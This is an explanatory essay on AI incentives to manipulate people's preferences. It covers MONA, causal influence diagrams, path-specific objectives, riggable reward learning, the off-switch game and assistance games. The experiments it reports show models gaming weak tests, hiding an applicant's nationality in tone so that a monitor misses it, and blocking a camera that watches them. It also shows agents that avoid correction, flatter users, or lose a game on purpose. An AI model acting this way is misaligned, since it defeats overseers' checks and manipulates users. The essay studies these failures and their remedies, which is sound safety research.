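In a programming experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its code passed these easily but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. When trained with MONA instead, the model earned less reward, but its code did better on the thorough tests.

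In a loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary. In the data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality on an application did not affect the decisions.

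The last experiment used a small grid on which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. With a long horizon, the agent blocked the camera with one box so that it could push both boxes in. With one-step training and accurate approval, it pushed in a single box, as intended. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but Farquhar and colleagues still found one that did not lead it to block the camera.

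None of these experiments involves a person whose preferences change. The programming experiment comes closest to influence, because the model's early actions set the standard for its later ones.

MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited. They presented it as preparation for much more capable systems.

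### What if the system can influence the overseer?

MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on what actually happens after the action. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone. An assistant's developers could make a similar mistake by basing approval on records of which replies had satisfied users. If soothing replies had satisfied earlier users, the overseer would approve of them, and the assistant would again have an incentive to soothe.

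Farquhar and colleagues say the safest option is for the overseer to ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. But this limits the system to plans the overseer could carry out. The researchers expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the system continues, without observing what it does next. A prediction market could assess more complicated plans, but its traders might notice a hack and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the action without knowing why it worked.

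The system can also influence the overseer within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to control its current approval, for instance by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well. They say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy. Letting the system explain its actions may help the overseer judge them, but it also gives the system more opportunity to mislead.

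In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed a different remedy for sycophancy, showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge a response. This should make it harder for a response to win approval just by sounding good. Farquhar and colleagues object that this makes approval depend on outcomes again, which can reward multi-step hacks. They prefer to keep judgements based on foresight and to counter single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving the overseer better tools.

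An overseer may also change over months of working with a system. MONA doesn't reward the system for making next month's overseer more lenient, but flattery that wins approval today could have that effect anyway. If developers then kept whichever version had the highest approval, this selection step, much like population-based training, could favour versions whose overseers had become easier to please.

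If users oversee the system themselves, it can change how its actions are judged by changing the users. A separate overseer reduces this problem, because soothing Alice does not directly change the overseer's opinion of soothing her. But the overseer still has to decide whether Alice's later contentment is a reason to approve, and MONA does not specify how to make that decision.

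## Can an agent be trained without any incentive to change what people want?

Shortening the horizon rules out useful long-term plans along with harmful ones. Developers could instead let the system plan ahead but score its plans so that changing a person's preferences never adds to the score. To do that, they have to trace every way an action can lead to reward and find the ones that involve changing those preferences.

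### Tracing the routes from action to reward

A causal influence diagram maps these routes as nodes joined by arrows. An action node, usually a square, is a choice the agent makes. A utility node, a diamond, is a quantity that training maximises. A chance node, a circle, is anything else that matters, such as a user's opinion. An arrow into an action node shows what the agent can observe before it acts. Any other arrow means that one thing can directly affect another. The arrows never form a loop, so a user's opinions before and after a recommendation need separate nodes.

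*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives the example of a recommender that chooses posts and whose utility is the number of clicks. The posts directly affect the clicks, because some posts suit the user better than others. They also affect the clicks indirectly, by influencing the user's later opinions. The user's original opinions affect the clicks too, but the posts can't change them because the posts come later.

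An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if affecting X is a means to higher utility. Formally, let U be the total utility under an optimal policy, and let U(Xₐ) be the utility if the agent acted as before but X took the value it would have had after some action a. The agent has the incentive if the expected values of U and U(Xₐ) differ under every optimal policy.

Everitt and colleagues prove that this incentive can exist only if the diagram has a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from the action through X to a utility node. If there is no path from the action to X, X has the same value whatever the agent does, and if there is none from X to a utility node, the value of X makes no difference to utility. In both cases, the two expected values are equal.

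If there is such a path, an incentive is possible but not certain, since the user's opinions might have no effect on clicks. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive even when the numbers are unknown, but it can't prove that one exists or show how strong it is. The incentive is a property of the decision problem, not of the agent's reasoning. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes it from intention, which concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

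The recommender's designers can remove its incentive to change the user's opinions by changing what it is rewarded for. They train a separate model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. The recommender still gains by choosing posts the user would like, but changing the user's opinions no longer affects its reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would click on before the recommender's posts influenced them. If it learned from clicks made late in long sessions, its predictions would include the effects of earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw that post by itself.

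### Delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize this fix in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for ("subtle") and easy to harm through deliberate action ("manipulable"). Their main example is a person's political beliefs.

A state can be subtle because no ranking of its possible values is defensible, or because nobody trusts the designers to write one. Sometimes the designers could write a reward, but the agent could disable whatever enforces it. Sometimes the law forbids deliberate influence, as it may with the market price of an asset. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as people ask judges to apply the law without regard to political consequences.

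An agent can have an incentive to change the delicate state even if that state is not part of the reward. The recommender's reward did not include opinions, but opinions affected clicks, so changing opinions could still raise the reward.

Removing an agent's incentive to change a delicate state makes the agent safe only if the state is also stable, so that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to harm it much. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily if pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and influences pull them in many directions.

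### Scoring an action as if the person had not changed

The method divides the world at each step t into a robust part Sₜ, for which designers can specify a reward, and a delicate part Zₜ. Normally an action can affect both parts, each part can affect the other, and both can affect the reward. The path-specific objective removes the causal links from the agent's actions and the robust state to the later delicate state, then calculates the reward.

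For a candidate action a, a default action ā and an expected policy π for later steps, the score is, apart from a constant,

U(π, a, Z_ā).

This is the total reward if the agent takes a and then follows π, while the delicate state develops as it would have after ā. Since no path now leads from the action to the delicate state, the agent has no instrumental control incentive over it.

To calculate the score, designers predict how the delicate state would develop after the default action. They then simulate each candidate action with the delicate state held to that prediction, and train the agent to choose the action with the highest score. The prediction must not depend on the candidate action, or the action could again affect the score through the delicate state.

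In Alice's thirty days of invented ratings, soothing her earned a total of 245 and encouraging her earned 180, because her ratings for soothing rose from 4 to 9 a day once her misgivings faded. If she would have kept her misgivings under the default, the path-specific objective scores soothing at 4 a day throughout, for a total of 120, so the assistant does better by encouraging her.

Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to predict the delicate state:

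- With a policy baseline, designers choose a trustworthy policy and simulate how the delicate state would develop under it.
- With a state baseline, they write a rule for how the delicate state tends to develop.
- With a fixed state, they assume that it stays as it is now.

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. The frozen preference model is an example of the fixed state. If designers instead predict the delicate state from the agent's own policy, they end up with the ordinary objective again, including the incentive to change what people want.

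### The person on the path

In the paper's smallest example, an agent is heading for an ice-cream cone. The long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the short path.

An ordinary agent barges the person out of the way, takes the short path and collects 10. A penalty of 11 for barging would reduce that total to −1 and solve the problem. Designers can write such a penalty here because the harm is obvious, but the method is meant for harms they can't specify.

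The path-specific objective holds the person's position fixed, so it scores every plan as though the person stayed on the path. Under this scoring, the agent gains nothing by barging or by taking the short path, so it takes the long path for a reward of 1.

The agent still responds to where the person really is. In another version, it acts at random a tenth of the time, so it occasionally knocks the person into the river by accident. When that happens, it takes the short path, because the person is already in the water. This agent's average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for accidental barging. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable, but the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river or to take care not to knock them in.

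### A test with simulated readers

Farquhar and colleagues also used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, in which users become more interested in whatever they see and training regularly copies the most successful recommenders. They ran each method 100 times for 2,000 steps. They treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the service as robust, reasoning that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service.

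The recommenders still learned from each current click. The path-specific objective replaced only the score that decided which recommenders to copy, because copying had revealed the incentive to change users. The researchers tried calculating this score with all three ways of predicting preferences. The fixed state used users' initial preferences, the policy baseline simulated random recommendations, and the state baseline made each user's favourite topic slightly more popular at every step.

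All three versions slowed the change in users' preferences compared with ordinary copying, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was about the same, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, the earlier remedy of rotating recommenders between groups of users, looked effective at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate and led to more preference change.

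The simulated users' preferences still changed under every method, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it shows people the same topics repeatedly. Removing the incentive only slowed the change. The paper shows the size of this reduction only as curves, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say how much change would have been right.

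### Scoring plans by the current reward function

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues analyse a related remedy, current-reward-function optimisation, which goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ is the reward function in force at step t. If its actions can change Θₜ, it can gain by making the later reward function easier to satisfy. Under the remedy, the agent at step k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead, so it scores every future state by the reward function in force at step k.

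They illustrate this with a version of the grid of rocks and diamonds in which the reward function wrongly favours rocks at first. A user on the grid corrects it if the agent passes by. Two tiles also let the agent switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent sets both to +1 and collects everything.

An agent that scores plans by its current reward function gains nothing by setting both to +1. Whether it accepts correction depends on how it predicts its own later actions. If it expects a later reward function to guide them, it has an incentive to preserve the current one, because a corrected reward function would lead it to remove the rocks it has just delivered. It therefore avoids the user. Everitt and colleagues call this agent "TI-considering" (TI stands for time-inconsistency). A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its current reward function will guide all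 its later actions. It neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles.

If a person's preferences replace the reward program, the TI-considering agent has an incentive for reward lock-in. The TI-ignoring agent would have no incentive to change the person or keep them the same, but only under assumptions that people rarely satisfy. One is that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A program on a server might meet this condition, but Alice's preferences do not, because she also acts on them herself. If she stops caring about her health, she will buy her own burgers. An assistant that scores her meals by her present concern for health therefore has an incentive to send her messages that keep her concerned.

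The path-specific objective accounts for this route. It fixes Alice's preferences at their default both when predicting what she will eat and when calculating the reward, so the assistant gets no reward for keeping her concerned.

| Objective | What the agent gains nothing by doing | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | – | It changes people to raise later ratings |
| Current reward function, TI-considering | Making the reward function easier to satisfy | It prevents correction or change |
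| Current reward function, TI-ignoring | Changing or preserving the reward function, if that function is private | It makes commitments that don't suit a later reward function |
| Path-specific objective | Changing or preserving the delicate state | It changes the delicate state as a side effect |

The problem with commitments is that the TI-ignoring agent does not prepare for a change of goal. An assistant that serves Alice's current wish for salads might sign her up for a year of non-refundable salad deliveries, without allowing for the chance that she will want something else by spring.

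Everitt and colleagues also consider scoring plans by the reward function that would have existed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. Farquhar and colleagues class this as a policy baseline. Its drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

### Why experiments can't supply the scores

Designers can estimate path-specific scores for effects within one step by trying different actions on real people and measuring the results, but this generally can't work for effects over several steps, however many people take part.

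This is difficult because one event can lie on both a permitted route and a blocked one. Suppose the assistant's suggestion leads Alice to eat a burger tonight instead of a salad. The meal affects how full she is tomorrow, which should count towards the score, and how much she likes burgers, which should not. Computing the score therefore requires the rating Alice would give tomorrow if she were as full as the burger would make her but had the tastes she would have after the salad. No experiment can produce this combination, because Alice eats one meal or the other, and that meal affects both her fullness and her tastes.

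Designers therefore need a causal model of the person to calculate the mixed case, and they must make assumptions that no experiment on her can fully check. They can build those assumptions into a simulation, but for real users they would need something like the network that Carroll and colleagues trained in 2022. Farquhar and colleagues cite an earlier version of that work as a promising start, but the network was least reliable for the recommenders that designers most need to detect.

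Even a poor prediction gives the agent no incentive to change the delicate state, as long as the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's action. But it may lead the scores to favour unhelpful actions, such as offering content that suits an outdated picture of the user.

An error in the diagram is more serious. If the designers leave out a route through the delicate state, or classify something delicate as robust, the objective can reward influence again. For example, treating loyalty as robust gives the recommender an incentive to build it by any available means. That incentive is reasonable if loyalty means satisfaction with good recommendations, but much less so if it includes dependence on the service. According to Farquhar and colleagues, deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

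### Influence without an incentive

The definition of an instrumental control incentive doesn't cover side effects, such as the one reallyeli suggested as an explanation for extreme content in real feeds. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user who would be radicalised by the content they find most interesting. A recommender that showed them this content would reliably radicalise them, even if it had no incentive to radicalise anyone.

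Recent models of conversation give some reason to doubt that beliefs are stable in the sense the method needs. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user who forms a hypothesis from initial evidence and a chatbot that then supplies examples that fit the hypothesis instead of examples drawn from the world. The user follows the rules of probability perfectly but mistakes these examples for independent evidence. If the initial evidence gave the hypothesis a 30% chance of being true, such users would become nearly certain of it and still be right only 30% of the time. This happens even if the chatbot aims only to give relevant examples and the user has no bias towards confirming what they already think.

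Warning users may not be enough either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models users who suspect that a chatbot is sycophantic but don't know how much. They quickly become sceptical of an extremely sycophantic chatbot, but a less obviously sycophantic one can still lead them into delusion. Both results concern idealised users, and real people also hear from friends, newspapers and other sources. Farquhar and colleagues argue that political beliefs are stable because people have such varied sources, but a long private conversation with one assistant reduces that variety.

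Side effects can also accumulate, because the default is reset to start from the person's current state at every decision. If the assistant accidentally makes Alice slightly less interested in her health today, tomorrow's default starts from that lower level of interest. The assistant has no incentive to change her at any single step, but the objective also gives it no incentive to restore the interest she would otherwise have had.

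Measuring change from the start of the interaction would not prevent all unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that scoring a system by the preferences a person would have had without it can still lead the system to change those preferences. Derek would have kept his ambition to be a poet if left alone, so this rule still favours making him one. His later dislike of the career is a side effect that adds nothing to the assistant's reward.

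An indifferent agent also won't protect people from other influences. If an advertiser is wearing down Alice's resolve to eat well, an assistant with a path-specific objective has no incentive to defend it. This has an advantage, because an assistant with a reason to defend her preferences might also have a reason to stop her from reconsidering them. But indifference makes the method a poor fit for teaching or therapy. If Alice asks for help to care more about her health, her assistant needs an incentive to change what she wants, which the method removes.

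### Language models

MONA, which adds an overseer's approval to one step of reward, is the closest application of these ideas to language models. Farquhar and colleagues prove that its agents gain nothing by controlling later states. Their proof relies on the same path rule, since the objective for the current action excludes later rewards. They also describe the recommender with a frozen preference model as a special case of MONA in which approval is the only reward. But MONA removes the incentive to influence anything later, whereas a path-specific objective blocks only the routes through delicate state and lets the agent plan for everything else.

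The loan experiment also shows that a model's behaviour doesn't depend only on its current incentives. The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so training rewarded the model for mentioning an applicant's nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still didn't mention nationality and conveyed it through tone instead, probably because it was already disposed not to mention it. A model that learned to flatter people in earlier training might keep flattering them after developers remove the incentive.

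A diagram of the training objective therefore can't establish what a trained model pursues. Experiments on the model may not settle this either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) looks for the causes of deception in language models and reports that none of the experimental designs it tested could show that a deceptive objective was the model's own. The formalism is still in use. For example, *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) draws on it for a new framework.

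A path-specific objective would raise a further problem for a chat assistant, because a good answer often works by changing what someone believes. If developers treat Alice's beliefs as delicate and hold them to a default, the assistant gets no reward for helping her understand her test result. If they treat only her preferences as delicate, it can again raise her ratings with false reassurance.

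## What goes wrong when an agent learns its reward function while acting on it?

Freezing a preference model removes a recommender's incentive to change its users, but the model goes out of date as their preferences drift. An assistant could instead keep learning what Alice wants while it serves her. Its actions would then affect what it learns, because they determine which questions she answers and her state when she answers them.

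*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time. Its main example is a child choosing between banking and medicine who asks one parent for advice. The parent's answer determines whether the child's reward function is R_B, which rewards becoming a banker, or R_D, which rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child gets a reward of 10 under R_B and 1 under R_D.

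A history is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations. The child has four possible histories, since it can ask either parent and hear either answer. A learning process is a rule that gives each candidate reward function a probability after each complete history. If the child asks its mother and she says "banker", R_B gets a probability of 1. The history includes the child's choice of whom to ask, so that choice may affect which reward function it ends up with. The size of this effect depends on what the parents would say.

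| What the parents would say | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always agree, and each answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Their answers are independent, and each is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

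### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Let P(R | hₙ, ρ) be the probability that the learning process ρ gives to reward function R after the complete history hₙ. The average reward function after that history is e(hₙ) = Σ P(R | hₙ, ρ) R, where the sum covers all the candidates. A child who is evenly undecided has the average ½R_B + ½R_D. The agent also has a prior ξ, which gives a probability to each environment μ it might be in. Armstrong and colleagues define the three properties as follows:

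- A process is unriggable if, from every point hₘ in the interaction, the expected average Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) e(hₙ) is the same for every policy π.
- A process is riggable if that expected average depends on the policy.
- A process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule η that gives the probability of each reward function from the environment alone, so that P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | hₙ, ξ), summed over environments.

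When the learning process is uninfluenceable, the agent's actions can reveal which environment it is in but cannot change which reward function is correct there. A causal influence diagram of such a process has no directed path from the agent's policy to the reward function. For example, when the parents always agree, the child can ask either one to learn which of two possible worlds it lives in.

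Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the case with independent answers shows that the reverse is not true. The child has a 50% chance of ending up with each reward function whichever parent it asks, so it cannot change the expected result. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will conclude that R_B is correct if it asks the mother and R_D if it asks the father. No rule based on the environment alone can give both results.

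An unriggable process makes the average reward function a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. A gambler's money is a martingale if every bet is fair, because it may go up or down but on average stays the same. The child's probability for R_B will jump from 50% to 0 or 100% when a parent answers, but the child cannot choose a question that makes it rise on average. An agent that can plan to become more confident of a particular conclusion is therefore doing something other than gathering evidence.

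A riggable process gives the agent this power. When the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask. An assistant is in the same position if it can predict how Alice will feel after a month of soothing and treats what she says at the end of the month as settling what was good for her. Armstrong and colleagues score the whole history by the reward function the agent has learned by the end, which resembles the final-reward objective that Carroll and colleagues describe.

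Armstrong adds in *Optimisation in manipulating humans: engineered fanatics vs yes men* that which reward function an agent pushes toward depends on how designers scale the candidates. If the child's designers multiplied R_D by 20, R_D would rank outcomes exactly as before, but a child who could rig the process would now ask its father.

### Reversing a process that the agent cannot rig

An agent can manipulate even an unriggable learning process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game. On heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins; on tails, it plays black and gets a reward of 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

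The process is unriggable because each reward function has a 50% chance whether or not the agent makes the swap. But the swap reverses what the designers meant the agent to learn, so the agent earns 1 when its opponent wins. Losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent makes the swap and then loses deliberately.

Armstrong and colleagues' Theorem 4 nevertheless shows that for every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of environments, that has the same average reward function after every history. Both processes also give the same predictions about what the agent will observe, so they have the same optimal policies.

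For the child whose parents answer independently, one such rule is:

- If both parents would say "banker", the reward function is 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D.
- If both would say "doctor", it is 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B.
- If they would disagree, it is ½R_B + ½R_D.

When the mother says "banker", the child can't tell whether its father would agree. The average of the reward functions for the two remaining possibilities is R_B, as in the original process. But the new rule gets this average by penalising success as a doctor when both parents favour banking, a penalty neither parent asked for.

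The theorem therefore offers less protection than it may seem to. It also applies to the chess agent, whose optimal policy stays the same, so the agent still loses on purpose. An uninfluenceable process prevents the agent from controlling which reward function is correct, but the rule linking environments to reward functions may still not be sensible.

### Accepting a certain loss

Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse than an alternative under every reward function it is considering. Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother now costs 1 point under both reward functions. Under R_B, asking the father is worth 10 and asking the mother 9. Under R_D, asking the father is worth 1 and asking the mother 0. Asking the father is better under both, but the child asks its mother because it then ends up with R_B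 and a reward of 9, instead of R_D and a reward of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of this kind. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if designers could replace its candidate reward functions with others, in a way that preserves mixtures between them, so that the optimal agent would accept a certain loss by all the new candidates. Many agents with riggable processes will never face such a choice, but the learning process itself doesn't prevent it.

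### Asking what the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. In their example, an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can rig this by writing the function itself. Doing so achieves nothing if the agent is instead told to maximise what someone would have written if the agent had not been turned on.

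Formally, the designers choose a default policy π and define the probability of each reward function in environment μ as

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(hₙ | π, μ) P(R | hₙ, ρ).

This is the probability that the original process would have arrived at R if the agent had followed π. The agent can try to learn what that result would have been but cannot change it.

Armstrong and colleagues compared ordinary and counterfactual learners on a small grid. The agent starts next to its father and two squares from its mother. Money, worth 10 under R_B, lies one step north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under R_D, lies one step south. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent stays evenly split between the two reward functions. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer defines the correct reward function. The table gives the rewards each agent's best policy earns under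 that function.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
| Independent, each answer equally likely | Asks the father and does what he says: 2.45 | Asks the mother and does what she says: 5.0 |
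| Always agree, each answer equally likely | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner already knows what its mother will say, but her answer counts only after it has asked. It therefore makes a pointless trip and loses 0.4 reward under both reward functions. In the second case, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking. While it stays undecided, the money counts for half of 10, and it calculates a total reward of 4.9 although its true reward is negative. This resembles an assistant that avoids a conversation because it has good reason to expect a complaint.

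The third result depends on the designers' decision that the mother is right. The ordinary learner loses reward there only because it asks the father, who is nearer, and it would do well if his answer were the standard. The first two failures don't depend on that decision, because the trip in the first case is wasteful under both reward functions and both parents in the second case would say "doctor".

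For Alice, the counterfactual standard might be what she would have said at the end of the month if nobody had switched the assistant on. The assistant would then gain nothing by soothing her, but the standard has the same drawbacks as Farquhar and colleagues' policy baseline. It leaves out anything she learned with the assistant's help, and it requires predicting how a month that never happened would have gone.

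Armstrong and colleagues also offer an algebraic fix, which prevents rigging by adding a correction after each action to keep the expected reward function constant. Suppose the mother is sure to say "banker", the father is equally likely to say either, and the default is to ask the mother. Asking the father would lower the expected weight on banking, so the fix adds ½R_B − ½R_D. If he says "banker", the child ends up with 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D, a reward function that nobody suggested and that again takes away reward for success as a doctor.

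Both repairs are hard to combine with ongoing correction by people. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to avoid rigging must therefore define many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify.

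### Assistance games

Assistance games are a well-known attempt to make an agent learn from people without giving it control over what it learns. A person and a machine act to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a prior over possible reward functions and updates it by watching the person act. The idea goes back to work by Alan Fern and colleagues in 2014 and by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

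The framework matches Russell's proposal in *Human Compatible* that a machine should aim to realise human preferences, be uncertain at first what they are, and rely on human behaviour as its ultimate source of information about them. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell stresses that the person also responds to the machine and may deliberately teach it. According to *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), this teaching can make assistance much more efficient than methods based on imitating the person.

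If the person's reward function is a fixed fact about the environment and the machine's model of their behaviour is correct, the machine's learning is what Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable. The machine can choose actions that reveal more about the reward function, but its actions can't change that function.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how a robot's uncertainty about what a person values can give it a reason to let that person switch it off. Suppose a robot is considering an action that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or press the off switch. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person knows the action's value and chooses rationally,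 waiting is worth 6 on average, because they will allow the action only when it helps them.

The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its next best option, which is 4 here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person is rational, this incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero. The off switch is useful to the robot because a person who presses it reveals that the action would have been bad.

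This argument depends on the robot being uncertain of U and the person being competent. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car should not let a toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. The argument also depends on what each side can observe. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a robot has no incentive to defer if it observes everything the person observes, and that simple attempts to restore the incentive, such as giving the person more information, can backfire.

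### When the hidden reward changes

These guarantees assume that the hidden reward function stays the same. A machine that can change it may mistake the effects of its influence for evidence about what the person wanted all along.

Suppose Alice's assistant initially considers it equally likely that she prefers salads or burgers. It assumes that her preference is fixed and that each choice she makes matches it 80% of the time. She chooses salad three times. After the assistant soothes her worries, she chooses burgers ten times. Each burger multiplies the odds in favour of burgers by 4 and each salad divides them by 4, so the final odds are 4⁷, or about 16,000 to 1. The assistant is now almost certain that she preferred burgers from the start.

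That certainty also removes its reason to defer. If Alice regrets the change and tries to cancel an order, the assistant will attribute this to her 20% error rate. By the logic of the off-switch game, waiting for her decision is worth only about 80% as much as going ahead with the order. Hadfield-Menell similarly proves that a robot that follows a person's orders can keep making mistakes indefinitely, however much it observes, if its model leaves out something the person cares about.

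A more flexible model of preferences can produce a worse result. In *Heroin model*, Armstrong describes a CIRL-style machine that can force heroin on a person or leave them alone. A person forced to take heroin desperately seeks more, while someone left alone mildly avoids it. The machine assumes that preferences can't change and that people act on them rationally. At first it believes heroin is bad for people, so it leaves them alone.

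Suppose a machine learns exactly how people behave both when someone forces heroin on them and when nobody does. If people are rational, the only preference that fits all of this behaviour is a strong desire for heroin in the first case and a mild aversion to it in the second. If satisfying the strong desire is worth 2 and respecting the mild aversion is worth 1, the machine forces heroin on the person, although by its own model it has not changed their preferences.

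More data won't correct this, because any behaviour is consistent with rationality if the preferences are complicated enough. Better predictions make the machine dangerous. The fault is in its assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour, which corresponds to the rule η in Armstrong and colleagues' later paper. By the machine's own standards, its learning is uninfluenceable.

A commenter on the post objected that the result depends on an arbitrary comparison. The person never chooses whether the machine will force heroin on them, so their behaviour can't show how the value of satisfying the craving compares with the value of being left alone. A reward function that subtracted 1,000 from every outcome after forced heroin would predict the same behaviour, but it would lead the machine to leave people alone. The commenter also suggested that if a person can affect an event but doesn't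 try to cause or prevent it, the machine could score the outcomes with and without the event equally, which would remove its incentive to interfere.

Armstrong agreed that comparing the two branches requires a common scale. He had assumed that how strongly people seek heroin shows how much reward they get from it. The commenter asked why it would not equally show how bad it is to go without. The evidence doesn't settle this, just as it doesn't reveal the extra 20 points of the elevated state in Carroll and colleagues' example. The objection shows that the machine would not necessarily force heroin on anyone, but the machine still might, because its choice depends on a prior that observation cannot correct.

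### Assistance games with changing preferences

In his essay, Russell lists the plasticity of human preferences among the important open problems, and he does not claim that assistance games solve this problem. He distinguishes between the philosophical question of how to decide for someone whose preferences change and the practical question of how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to make preferences easier to satisfy.

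Some extensions of the framework let the person's knowledge change while the reward stays fixed. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a person repeatedly asks a robot to choose one of several options and learns how good each is only by trying it. A robot that assumes the person already knows which option is best will misread early experiments as settled preferences, while one that models the person's learning is more likely to understand them. This would help an assistant whose user is still discovering what they like. It does not cover a user whose preferences the assistant has changed, because each option still has one true value.

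*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) treats a person's objective, such as how they prefer to reach for a cup, as something a robot can influence. The robot is not explicitly trying to teach, but it aims to complete the task with as little intervention as possible, so it benefits if the person comes to prefer the right movement. The designers give the robot the correct objective in advance. That is reasonable for a physical task with a known best solution, but it takes for granted whose preferences should count.

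In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues (2026) allow the person's preference to change in every round. In each of T rounds, the person sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive a reward that depends on the preference. The researchers compare the total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight.

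Their algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that benchmark, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. Increasing the number of rounds sixteenfold therefore roughly halves the shortfall per round. If the person and assistant agree beforehand on a code for signalling a change of policy, a fourfold increase is enough to halve it. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share of the benchmark unless a widely doubted conjecture in computer science is true.

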